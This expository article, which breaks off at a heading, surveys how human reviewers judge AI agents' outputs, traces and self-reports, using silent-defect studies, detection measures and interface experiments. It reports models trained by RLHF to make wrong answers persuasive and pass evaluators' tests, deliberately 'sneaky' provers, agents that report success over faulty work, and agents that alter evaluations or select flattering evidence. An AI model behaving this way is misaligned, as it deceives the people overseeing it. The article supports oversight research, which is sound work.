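# What human reviewers should be shown of an AI system's work: outputs, intermediate artefacts and self-presentation

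## What does a reviewer see of an AI system's work, and how is good review measured?

In human review of AI work, a person decides whether something an AI system produced is good enough to use. This is part of what regulators call human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define such oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene where its operation or output creates a risk. Intervention depends on monitoring because reviewers can correct only the errors they notice.

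Reviewers seldom watch an AI system work. The software's designers choose whether reviewers see a finished document, a list of steps, a paragraph of explanation, or a chat with an assistant that has a name and a friendly tone. That choice has become harder with AI agents, which take a goal in ordinary language, plan how to reach it and carry out the plan with software tools. One request can lead to hundreds of steps, and the person who made the request may look at none of them until the end.

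### One bug fix, three channels

Suppose a developer at an online shop notices that the monthly sales report leaves out orders from the last day of the month, and asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent writes a short plan to find the function that selects the orders, correct the date range and run the tests. It then makes a series of tool calls, which are requests to the surrounding software to open a file, edit a line or run a command. Between calls it writes reasoning text, in which it works out that the range runs up to and including midnight at the start of the last day. It moves the end to midnight at the start of the next month, and the tests pass. In a closing message, the agent reports that it has restored the missing orders and that all tests pass.

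Both statements are true, but the code is wrong. The range still includes its end point, and the shop's subscription renewals are time-stamped at exactly midnight on the first, so every renewal is now counted in two months. No test covers renewals, so no test fails. This is a silent defect, meaning an error in work that runs or reads normally. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) create such defects by changing one documented behaviour of a program so that its existing tests pass before and after the change, while a test they wrote for that behaviour passes before and fails after. They use the defects to evaluate AI monitors, but the same method would work for human reviewers.

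The agent's work reaches the reviewer through three channels. The output is the finished product, here the code change, which programmers usually read as a "diff" comparing old lines with new ones. Intermediate artefacts are the records of the process that a reviewer can still inspect: the plan, the tool calls, the reasoning text and the test results. Self-presentation covers the system's statements about itself and its work, along with its tone, name and role. It includes the closing message, or self-report, and would include a job title such as "senior engineer".

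Real sessions contain much the same material. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers, with the users' prompts, the agents' replies, the tool calls and their results, and the code that developers finally kept. Only about 6,600 of the sessions include reasoning text, so a reviewer cannot count on having it.

Reviewers may need to look beyond the output because an agent can reach an acceptable answer without following the required method. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a case from a computational biology laboratory, where researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory's rule is to average each fly's speed and then average across flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the group. By luck, that fly was close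 to the average, so the answer fell within tolerance, and the shortcut was visible only in the intermediate steps. Whether this work counts as faulty depends on whether the reviewer is accepting a number or a method, so anyone measuring review has to settle that first.

### Records kept by software and text from the agent

The channels sort material by its place in the task, but a reviewer also needs to know who made each record. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compare plans, logs and reports from real coding sessions. They point out that an agent writes its plan and report, while the surrounding software writes the action log, adding an entry each time the agent calls a tool.

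| Material | Channel | Who made the record | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Intermediate artefact | Agent | Whether the agent understood the request |
| Action log | Intermediate artefact | Surrounding software | Which files the agent changed and which commands ran |
| Reasoning text | Intermediate artefact | Agent | Which assumptions the agent stated |
| Test results | Intermediate artefact | Test software | Whether the code passes those particular tests |
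| Code change | Output | Agent wrote the code, other software computed the diff | What the program will now do |
| Closing message | Self-presentation | Agent | Which results the agent claims |

An agent's account of its work comes from the same process that did the work, so it can repeat that process's mistakes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, states that database fields, code diffs, test results and transaction receipts can give evidence independent of the model's narrative, while fluent explanation verifies nothing.

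Recorded evidence has limits too, though. A log entry shows that a command ran and what text came back, but not whether it was the right command to run. The shop's test results were genuine but irrelevant to renewals, and if the agent had written the tests itself, the software would have correctly recorded a pass against a standard the agent had set. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that an agent may also alter what is being evaluated, or select evidence that makes a wrong action look successful. Text from the agent is sometimes the only place where an assumption is stated. If the reasoning text had included "no order falls exactly on midnight", a developer who knew about the renewals could have caught the defect there.

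In practice, the two kinds of evidence are mixed together. A trace, the display of an agent's steps, often shows log entries and the agent's commentary in one scrolling column. Sun and colleagues separate the paragraphs of the agent's replies in each session from its tool calls, and pair each call with its result. Outside software, a goal like "make this document accurate" has no test suite, and a reviewer of a written report may have almost nothing except text from the system under review.

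### Before, during and after

The same person sees different things depending on when they look. Passi and Singh distinguish steering before the agent runs, monitoring while it runs and auditing after it finishes. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) split the first stage into a priori control, where a developer sets up the agent before giving it a task, and co-planning, where developer and agent work out the steps together.

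In the sales-report case, the developer could have barred the agent from the live database and approved its plan, but neither would have exposed the defect. The plan item "correct the date range" was right, but as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes, someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level detail. A developer watching the run could have stopped the agent at the faulty edit, but only if they noticed it among all the other calls and could judge it while the agent moved on. After the run, the developer has the complete change, the test results and more time, but the agent may already have sent the wrong totals to the accountants. If an agent asks for approval only after an irreversible step, the request merely notifies the person of something they can no longer prevent.

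A detection figure therefore means little unless it is reported with when the reviewer looked and what was on the screen. The measures below best fit review after the fact, because the work is no longer changing and the reviewer gives one verdict. For monitoring, it would also be useful to know how long an error continued before someone stopped it.

### Why accuracy is a poor measure

Take 100 pieces of agent work, of which 20 are faulty, and three imaginary reviewers who either accept or flag each piece.

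| Reviewer | Faulty pieces flagged (of 20) | Sound pieces flagged (of 80) | Correct verdicts (of 100) | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Tom | 12 | 8 | 84 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Ruth | 16 | 20 | 76 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Ines accepts everything, so she detects no faults, yet she is right 80 times out of 100. That makes her more accurate than Ruth, who finds more faults than anyone. Sound pieces outnumber faulty ones four to one, so accuracy depends mostly on verdicts on sound work. The problem gets worse as faults become rarer. If 5 pieces in 100 were faulty, Ines would be right 95 times and Tom, at his present rates, about 88.

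Measuring two rates separately avoids this problem. The detection rate is the share of faulty work that the reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound work flagged. The two should be reported together, because a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

To get from two rates to one figure for skill, researchers borrow signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception and which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to people who oversee AI. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the standard version. Each piece of work leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Faulty pieces arouse more of it on average, but the two ranges overlap. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold, the criterion. Lowering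 the threshold catches more faults and raises more false alarms. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for faulty work and for sound work, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. For Tom, z(0.6) is 0.25 and z(0.1) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.5. Ruth's d′ is also about 1.5. They are equally good at telling faulty work from sound work, but Ruth needs less evidence before she flags a fault. A second quantity, c, measures this difference and is minus half the sum of the same two z values. It is 0.51 for Tom, who leans towards accepting work, and −0.08 for Ruth, who has almost no bias either way. Ruth lets 4 fewer faults through but raises 12 more false alarms, so an employer should prefer her if a missed fault does more than three times as much harm as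 a needless rejection.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, argue for distinguishing sensitivity from threshold because an interface's design can move the threshold without affecting accuracy. The two problems also need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items late in a shift. The usual cause is a change in threshold, and in such cases a remedy for reduced sensitivity would not help.

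d′ rests on assumptions: that suspicion follows a normal curve for both kinds of work, with equal spread. Plain accept-or-flag verdicts cannot test either of them; that takes graded ratings. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 cause trouble as well, because their z values are infinite. A common repair adds half a case to each count of flags and one to each total. Apply it to Ines and she comes out with a d′ of about 0.5 for having flagged nothing, purely because the faulty pile is smaller than the sound one. That is reason enough to read the raw rates first.

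A reviewer can also detect a problem without finding the actual fault. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment in which the overseers are themselves language models, counts a "right-reason hit" only when the overseer names the requirement that the work violated. A developer who rejected the sales-report fix over an untidy variable name would score a detection without having found the fault. Misses also have different causes. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the relevant cue was available, whether the overseer noticed it, and whether the overseer interpreted it correctly. In the sales report, the faulty comparison is on a line that the agent never touched, so a display of changed lines alone would omit it. On a fuller display, a reviewer might skim past it, or read it and not know when renewals fall. All three cases count as misses in the detection rate, but only the first calls for a different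 display.

### Verdicts when the AI is wrong

In some experiments, people answer a question themselves with an AI's answer available. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) splits human accuracy in such experiments into q₀, the accuracy on items the AI got wrong, and q₁, the accuracy on items the AI got right. In accept-or-flag review, q₀ is the detection rate and q₁ is one minus the false alarm rate.

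The split shows a failure that the total hides. Say Tom receives a new review aid and now flags 8 of the 20 faulty pieces and 3 of the 80 sound ones. He is right 85 times instead of 84, and his d′ is still about 1.5, but he used to catch 12 of the faulty pieces. The aid has made him more willing to accept work, so he wrongly flags fewer sound pieces but misses more of the faulty ones he was needed to catch.

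Readers of the original papers should check the definitions, because the same words can mean opposite things. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calls accepting correct advice a hit and accepting wrong advice a false alarm, and counts both only when the person at first disagreed with the AI. Over-reliance broadly means accepting AI work that is wrong, but *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts it only when a person first decided correctly, then saw wrong advice and switched. This narrower definition can't be applied to a developer who delegated the whole bug fix, because the developer made no decision before the AI contributed.

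### Time and confidence

Time per item is how long a reviewer takes to reach a verdict. If Tom spends six minutes on each piece, his 12 detections take an average of 50 minutes each. If a shorter display halved his time but let him find only 9 faults, the average would fall to about 33 minutes, but he would miss three more faults. Time and detection rate should therefore be reported separately, because time per detection can improve even when the reviewer catches fewer faults.

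Calibration is the match between confidence and correctness. As *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) puts it, someone who reports 70% confidence across many judgements should be right about 70% of the time. Overconfidence means that confidence exceeds accuracy, and it matters in review because a confident reviewer stops looking. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) separates calibration from a second property, how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. If Tom, who is right 84% of the time, attached 84% confidence to every verdict, he would be perfectly calibrated, but his confidence wouldn't help a colleague decide which verdicts to recheck. How experimenters ask about confidence also limits what they can learn. Shi and colleagues use a five-point scale from "not at all" to "completely confident", which can show whether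 confident answers are right more often but can't show overconfidence unless somebody translates the words into percentages.

### Why trust and preference cannot stand in

All the measures of detection require someone to know which pieces are faulty, so experimenters plant the errors or pay experts to find them. Asking people how much they trust a system, or which screen they prefer, is far cheaper, which probably explains some of its popularity.

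The answers concern trust rather than the quality of review. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. A person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Ines might accept everything because she has complete faith in the agent or because she has a deadline at noon, and her verdicts would be identical. Trust is also a general impression of a system, whereas review requires a separate judgement on each piece of work. A display that made reviewers more trusting could easily lead them to flag less of both the faulty and the sound work, without making them better at telling the two apart.

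Another problem with relying on reviewers' preferences is that reviewers can report quite accurately that a screen was clear and pleasant to use, but they can't report the faults they missed, because they would have flagged any they knew about.

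## How well can reviewers judge the finished output alone?

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people judge finished work by planting faults in code written by a programming agent and recording how 36 people checked it. The participants had the finished code, a brief listing the requirements, and a panel for running the code on their own inputs. They could also question the agent.

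### What people remember of their own checking

Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its work without looking closely. The interviewees said they checked less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry, and when the tool had already been right several times. Some checked less on purpose, and one called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. Others realised only later that they had done so, usually because something had broken. One said that discovering an AI had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

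Interviewees also described staying busy without evaluating anything. They approved commands or told the agent to fix whatever had gone wrong, and stopped when the result seemed to work. Twelve people's recollections aren't enough to estimate how many errors got through, but they gave the researchers a hypothesis to test, that people look closely only after something visibly fails.

### Six small programs with planted faults

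Each participant in the experiment completed six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent wrote one correct function, one with a silent defect that the ready-made tests missed, and one with a visible defect that they caught. A comment beside the failed test result explained the visible defect. Participants could not move on until the code passed the tests. The instructions said that the tests covered only basic behaviour, so participants had no reason to treat a pass as proof that the code was correct.

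| Task | Silent defect | Input that exposes it | Participants who repaired it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Back-to-back classes count as overlapping | Two classes that share a boundary time | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | A member's second class goes missing | One member checked in to two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's status | The first reading wins, not the latest | Readings out of time order | 4 of 12 |
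| Build a waiting list | The first request listed wins, not the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Capital letters matter again after sorting | The same tag in capitals and lower case | 6 of 12 |
| Total each member's bill | Refunds have no effect | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

Participants readily identified the visible failures but repaired only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The repair rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, a spread the researchers had not anticipated from their pilot. The hardest defect was a "less than or equal to" where "less than" belonged, the same kind of boundary error as in the sales report. With a different choice of six defects, the average could easily have been 20% or 60%, so 39% shouldn't be read as a general rate for programmers.

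### Where the checking broke down

The logs allowed the researchers to follow each of the 71 cases from the first check to the repair.

| Stage reached | Cases | Cases that ended before it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent delivered a silent defect | 71 | – |
| Participant checked something beyond the required tests | 65 | 6 relied on those tests alone |
| Participant checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 23 made only general checks |
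| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 5 examined a different risk |
| Participant understood the evidence | 30 | 5 misread it |
| Participant repaired the defect | 26 | 4 failed to fix it |

Two more participants repaired the defect by another route, at least one of them by reading the code, which brings the total to 28.

Hardly anyone skipped checking, but participants most often missed errors because their checks were too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. To find the error in the billing task, a participant had to enter a charge and a matching refund and see that the balance wasn't zero. A general check would probably have found nothing, and even a sensible test of cancelled charges would have passed. One participant on the tag task made a similarly specific check after noticing that the supplied example never mixed capitals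 and lower case. They tried mixing them and saw the code fail. Another participant ran the tests, saw them pass and assumed the solution was correct.

In 34 of the 43 unrepaired cases, the participant never produced any evidence of the fault, although the faulty line was visible in the editor throughout. In five others, the participant saw the evidence but misread it. In the last four, the participant found the fault but couldn't fix it, so 39% is the repair rate, while the detection rate, which counts everyone who recognised the defect, is about 45%. Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often participants "corrected" code that was already right, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

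Participants' confidence was a poor guide to which cases had gone wrong. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that the code met every requirement, and in 34 of the 43 unrepaired cases they answered 4 or 5. Average confidence was higher on the back-to-back classes, where one person in twelve succeeded (4.08), than on the tags, where half succeeded (3.83). Rechecking the task with the lowest confidence first would therefore have meant starting with the tags, where people did better.

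Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a little more useful when compared within the same person. The sixteen people who repaired one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they repaired. Comparisons between people showed nothing reliable.

Participants also spent longer on the defects they repaired than on those they didn't, 10.8 minutes against 5.8. Part of that gap must be time spent on the repair itself, so it doesn't prove that slower checking would have found more. Skill seems to matter too. Beginners repaired 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

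### What changed in the second round

After three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had performed. In the next round they repaired 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to check (about 92% did in each round), but their checks were better. In the first round, checks produced evidence of the defect in 15 cases, and participants understood it in 11. In the second, checks produced evidence in 20 cases, and participants understood it in 19. Average confidence fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09.

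The experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of practice, because every participant got the feedback. One participant did say that an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap in the later tasks. But suspicion may also have made people flag more good work as well as bad, which a false alarm rate would have revealed. Outside a laboratory, few developers ever get a list showing which of their recent approvals were mistakes.

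Visible failure may have had a shorter effect. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, one correct task undoes most of the extra care that a failure prompts.

Reviewers miss errors outside programming too. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted in the AI's ratings and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct ratings. This gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7, so these experts were somewhat worse than the imaginary Tom at telling faulty work from sound work and leaned further towards accepting work. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point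 errors. Even when experts disagreed with an AI rating, they seldom revised their own ratings.

### The case for reading the output anyway

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, gives a reason not to leave the job to automated checks, even when human reviewers have a detection rate below one half. Wu built and runs a personal assistant that uses language models to carry out about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to a person over messaging apps. Over eight weeks, Wu wrote up 22 incidents in which something went wrong without any usable warning. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 further checks showed no problem through most of the incidents. Wu estimates that a person looking at what the system sent its user caught roughly 70% of the failures.

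Many of the clues were simple, such as a digest that seemed shallow, an analysis that arrived in two windows instead of one, or a missing report from the day before. No programmer had written a test for whether a digest seemed shallow, but a regular reader could notice it. Wu now sets aside half an hour a week to read the output as a user would, with a rule against writing code during that time.

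The 70% is a share of discoveries, not a detection rate. It can't show how many failures the reader missed, since Wu could only write up those that somebody eventually noticed. It also doesn't fairly compare people with software. As Wu acknowledges, the collection includes an incident only if the automated indicators stayed green while it was happening, which excludes anything the tests caught at once. The study covered one system and one human operator, who knew the system from the inside and classified the incidents with an AI collaborator and no independent check. The figure still supports Wu's claim that a reader can outdo a mature set of checks.

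The same incidents show how output review fails. In one, a malformed character broke a request, and the next step received the resulting error messages in place of notes from the user's reading. A language model turned them into a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The assistant sent this out as a routine digest, and nothing was wrong with the prose. In another, a weekly review had been reduced to leftover headings but looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks. Across the collection, failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

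Wu's system wrote a convincing false report by accident. Training that rewards a model for work people find convincing could make such results more common.

### When training rewards approval

Developers commonly refine language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and developers adjust the first model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. If the raters sometimes approve wrong answers, the training can reinforce whatever made those answers look right.

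In 2024 this worry was plausible, but there was little evidence for it from human reviewers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested it with two small open models. One answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. For each task, the researchers took 250 questions and had people judge answers from before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which.

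For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per answer with the passage to hand. For the programs, they hired ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could write and run tests. They report "false positives", meaning wrong answers that a person approved. These count as misses here, so the detection rate is the share of wrong answers that reviewers did not approve.

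| Task and source of the reward | Detection rate before training | After | Wrong verdicts overall before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 59% | 35% | 43% | 59% |
| Reading, general preferences between chatbot answers | 53% | 30% | 41% | 48% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests for each problem | 70% | 52% | 31% | 46% |

Evaluators approved more of the trained models' work, although it was hardly more correct. In the first reading condition, their judgements were less accurate than chance. They were still trying, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the models were trained, and after training they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests.

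The evaluators' comments and the outputs suggest why evaluators missed the errors. Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, and some of its invented evidence was nonsense. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was relevant. The trained programming model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas earlier wrong programs typically failed the first one. Its code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on testing, and training had already prepared the model to pass their tests. In one example, an evaluator accepted a program that passed only 27% of the benchmark's full tests, while an earlier attempt that passed 58% was rejected.

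Later work casts doubt on the explanation, but not on the human measurements. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were never given the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was. The model being trained was given only the opening of each passage, which in about 86–88% of examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and could mainly learn to be persuasive.

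Chandna and colleagues then repeated one reading condition with the full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In their rerun of the original setup, it had fallen somewhat while the reward rose. When they put the missing-passage problems back but kept the newer model, accuracy no longer fell but stayed close to chance. The missing text was therefore enough to stop the model from learning to answer correctly, but the fall in accuracy also depended on other details of the setup. In the programming task, too, about a third of the prompts had been cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

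The original team argued that the limited information was realistic because human raters often can't check everything. This argument has some merit, since a rater with three minutes and a long passage is in a similar position. But the 2024 paper presented its setup as ordinary RLHF and didn't mention the missing passages. The paper is now weak evidence about how often normal training makes models misleading.

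The human study remains good evidence about reviewers. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun it, and whatever produced the trained models' answers, people found their errors much harder to detect. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related result from a different setup, in which more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating after RLHF, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and selectively true statements became more frequent. The study measured satisfaction and language, not whether evaluators could spot errors, so it supports the suspicion that responses can get approval without being accurate, but it doesn't show what reviewers would miss.

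### Training solutions to be checkable

Training might also make errors easier to see, not just harder. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with primary-school maths word problems, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. Legible reasoning here means reasoning that a person can easily check.

One experiment began by rewarding a model only for correct final answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and ended up largely unintelligible. People checking them became slower and less accurate. This is compatible with an extra test by Wen and colleagues, in which a model trained on true correctness misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong. Rewarding correct answers doesn't encourage a model to make wrong ones persuasive, but it does nothing to keep the working readable.

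The remedy was a game between two language models. The prover writes solutions. The verifier, a much smaller model, reads a solution and gives it a score for how likely it is to be right. Training goes in rounds:

1. The researchers divide the problems into two halves, one for each model, so that the two never train on the same problem.
2. They train the verifier on a balanced mixture of correct and incorrect solutions until it scores correct ones higher. In the opening round these come from the prover in its initial state.
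3. They train the prover by reinforcement learning. For each problem, a prompt assigns it one of two roles at random. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for solutions that are correct and score well with the verifier. In the "sneaky" role it earns reward for solutions that are incorrect and score well.
4. They add the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, to the verifier's training material. Both models go back to their starting state, and the next round begins.

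The reward in step 3 depends on how a solution compares with others. The prover writes several solutions to the same problem, and V′ is a solution's verifier score minus the average score of that group. Then:

- if V′ is zero or less, the reward is −1;
- if V′ is positive and the solution suits the role, the reward is V′;
- if V′ is positive and the solution doesn't suit the role, the reward is −V′.

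Suppose four solutions score 3, 2, 1 and 0. Subtracting the average of 1.5 gives V′ values of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. If the top solution is wrong and the second is right, the sneaky role earns 1.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second, while the helpful role earns −1.5 and 0.5. The other two solutions earn −1 in either role because the verifier scored them below average.

The sneaky prover exposes the verifier's weaknesses. A verifier trained only on honest mistakes might rely on superficial signs, such as a tidy layout. The sneaky prover finds wrong solutions with those signs, and the next verifier trains on them and has to learn more reliable ones. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find a convincing wrong solution. The results also depended on the gap in size between the models. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's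 computing power, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool.

The researchers wanted solutions that people could check, so they asked 75 contractors to judge solutions in at most 45 seconds each, without paper or a calculator. The contractors made 15,983 judgements. Over successive rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these about as well as the untrained model's solutions, although the helpful prover solved considerably more problems.

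That is a real success, but a narrower one than it may sound. Contractors saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, and the paper reports only their overall accuracy, so the improvement might have come from catching more faults or from wrongly rejecting less sound work. Forty-five seconds may be enough to judge a school problem but not a pull request or a legal memo. The paper's abstract also states that people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, but this comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed because practice or fatigue could have affected the result. If the decline is real, the method produces one model whose work is easier to check and another whose errors are harder to find, so a reviewer needs to know which model wrote a solution.

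Training for legibility also lowered accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, while the model trained only for correct answers solved about 80%. They try to avoid this loss by training a solver only to get the answer right, then having a separate translator rewrite its solution in a form that a verifier can check, keeping the same answer. A sneaky translator learns to make wrong answers convincing, as before. In a test on 1,024 problems, 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct, compared with 57.0% for the solver and 22.3% for their version of the older method. Some of the gap between the two methods may be because their version of the older one gave the prover no room to reason before writing its proof.

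Kim and Lee describe the translations as shorter and better structured, which is encouraging, but they did not test them on people, and a reviewer would like a shorter solution whether or not it helped. The translator must keep the solver's answer but need not keep its reasoning. This would matter to someone who had to approve the solver's method, but it need not trouble someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right, because a valid proof establishes the answer no matter how the solver found it.

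### Which errors an output can reveal

A reviewer can recognise an error from the output alone only if the error changed the output and the reviewer has something to compare the output against. Ordinary expectations are enough for recognising missing reports, duplicated messages and code that crashes, which is why a regular reader did so well on Wu's system.

Breaches of a stated requirement are harder to spot. The requirement gives the reviewer a standard, but the output looks normal until somebody tries an input that exposes the breach or reads the line that causes it. Telling people to check more carefully probably won't help much, because they were already checking in 65 of 71 cases. They needed to know which requirements the passing tests didn't cover. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that software could point these out, but they haven't tested this.

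Whether a reader can catch a false statement about the world depends on what they already know. In another of Wu's incidents, a model wrote in a digest that the user's own project had just released a new version, and the user could see at once that this was wrong. The same user couldn't have judged the story about Hugging Face without an outside source, however slowly they read it. A fluent text gives little sign of which sentences need that kind of check.

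Some errors don't show in the output. A failed backup doesn't affect that day's digest, and the fruit-fly agent that measured only one fly still produced a number within tolerance. A reviewer can find these errors only in the system's records or the workflow that produced the result.

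## Do records of the agent's steps help reviewers find errors?

Most agent products offer reviewers a trace to help them find errors that don't show in the output. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of whether traces help. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research interface for a computer-use agent. The agent operates a web browser much as a person would, and can also run code and handle files.

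Magentic-UI displays the agent's plan, then a description of each action, with summaries of groups of actions. It also stores browser screenshots, and clicking the icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. When the agent finishes, its final answer appears in the same column.

### Small errors in a long trace

In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology firm ran three tasks at once. All were familiar with agents but had never used Magentic-UI. They could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again after seeing an answer. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets.

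The calculation is easy. It adds up the family's day tickets, multiplies the total by four and subtracts the price of the passes. Any mistake in a ticket price is multiplied by four, so a price $5 too low makes the saving look $20 smaller. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer.

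The agent had also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI raised the question and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment. The aquarium's prices also varied by day, and the three participants who noticed this each wanted a different calculation. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues counted the agent's default choices as correct unless a participant had asked for something else, so a stricter standard would have produced more failures.

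Participants described the trace as wordy and repetitive. Several looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only if the answer seemed unlikely. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official site, said that this rather defeated the point, and trusted it anyway.

The other tasks went better. Participants and agent failed in five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes and in one of nine attempts to order a pizza. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the text of the trace, which listed three items added to the cart, although the browser showed that the cart held only two.

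These figures measure what a person and an agent achieved together, so they don't give a detection rate. Someone who spotted the guessed price but couldn't find the real one still counts as a failure. The study also had no second display to compare with the trace, but the next study added one.

### Flowcharts, citations and lists of requirements

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. The flowchart had a box for each important action and arrows for their order. The citation display was a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots. The specification display listed requirements and assumptions separately. Requirements were conditions the answer had to meet, such as a train search being set to Friday, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. Assumptions were choices the agent made that affected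 the answer, such as pricing a museum membership without guests.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged finished runs. They saw two wrong answers and one right answer with each display, and the full trace was available beside the display.

| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers | Average time on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
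| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds | 320 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds | 574 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds | 492 seconds |

The percentages behind this order correspond to only 9, 12 and 15 successes out of 23. Each display also had its own set of tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to find. Participants could answer yes, no or "insufficient information", and the first author decided which tasks the last answer suited.

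Taken at face value, the figures suggest that people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with citations than with the flowchart. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.9 in both cases, after the standard correction for rates of 0 and 1. People using citations caught more errors but also doubted more right answers, which fits a lower threshold for judging an answer wrong. With the specification, d′ was about 2.1, although one more false alarm among its 12 right answers would lower that noticeably.

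The specification was also slow to use. Participants spent almost two minutes longer on wrong answers with it than with the flowchart, partly because they went back to the full trace more often. They did so eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with citations. One participant complained that the context was "very torn apart". The lists may have helped partly by sending people back to the evidence. If so, removing the trace to save time would lose some of the benefit.

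Participants' preferences wouldn't have been enough to choose between the displays. On average, they ranked the specification first and the original Magentic-UI trace last, but when the researchers asked eight of them which display best supported checking, the original trace came first.

### Why a reasonable process is weak evidence

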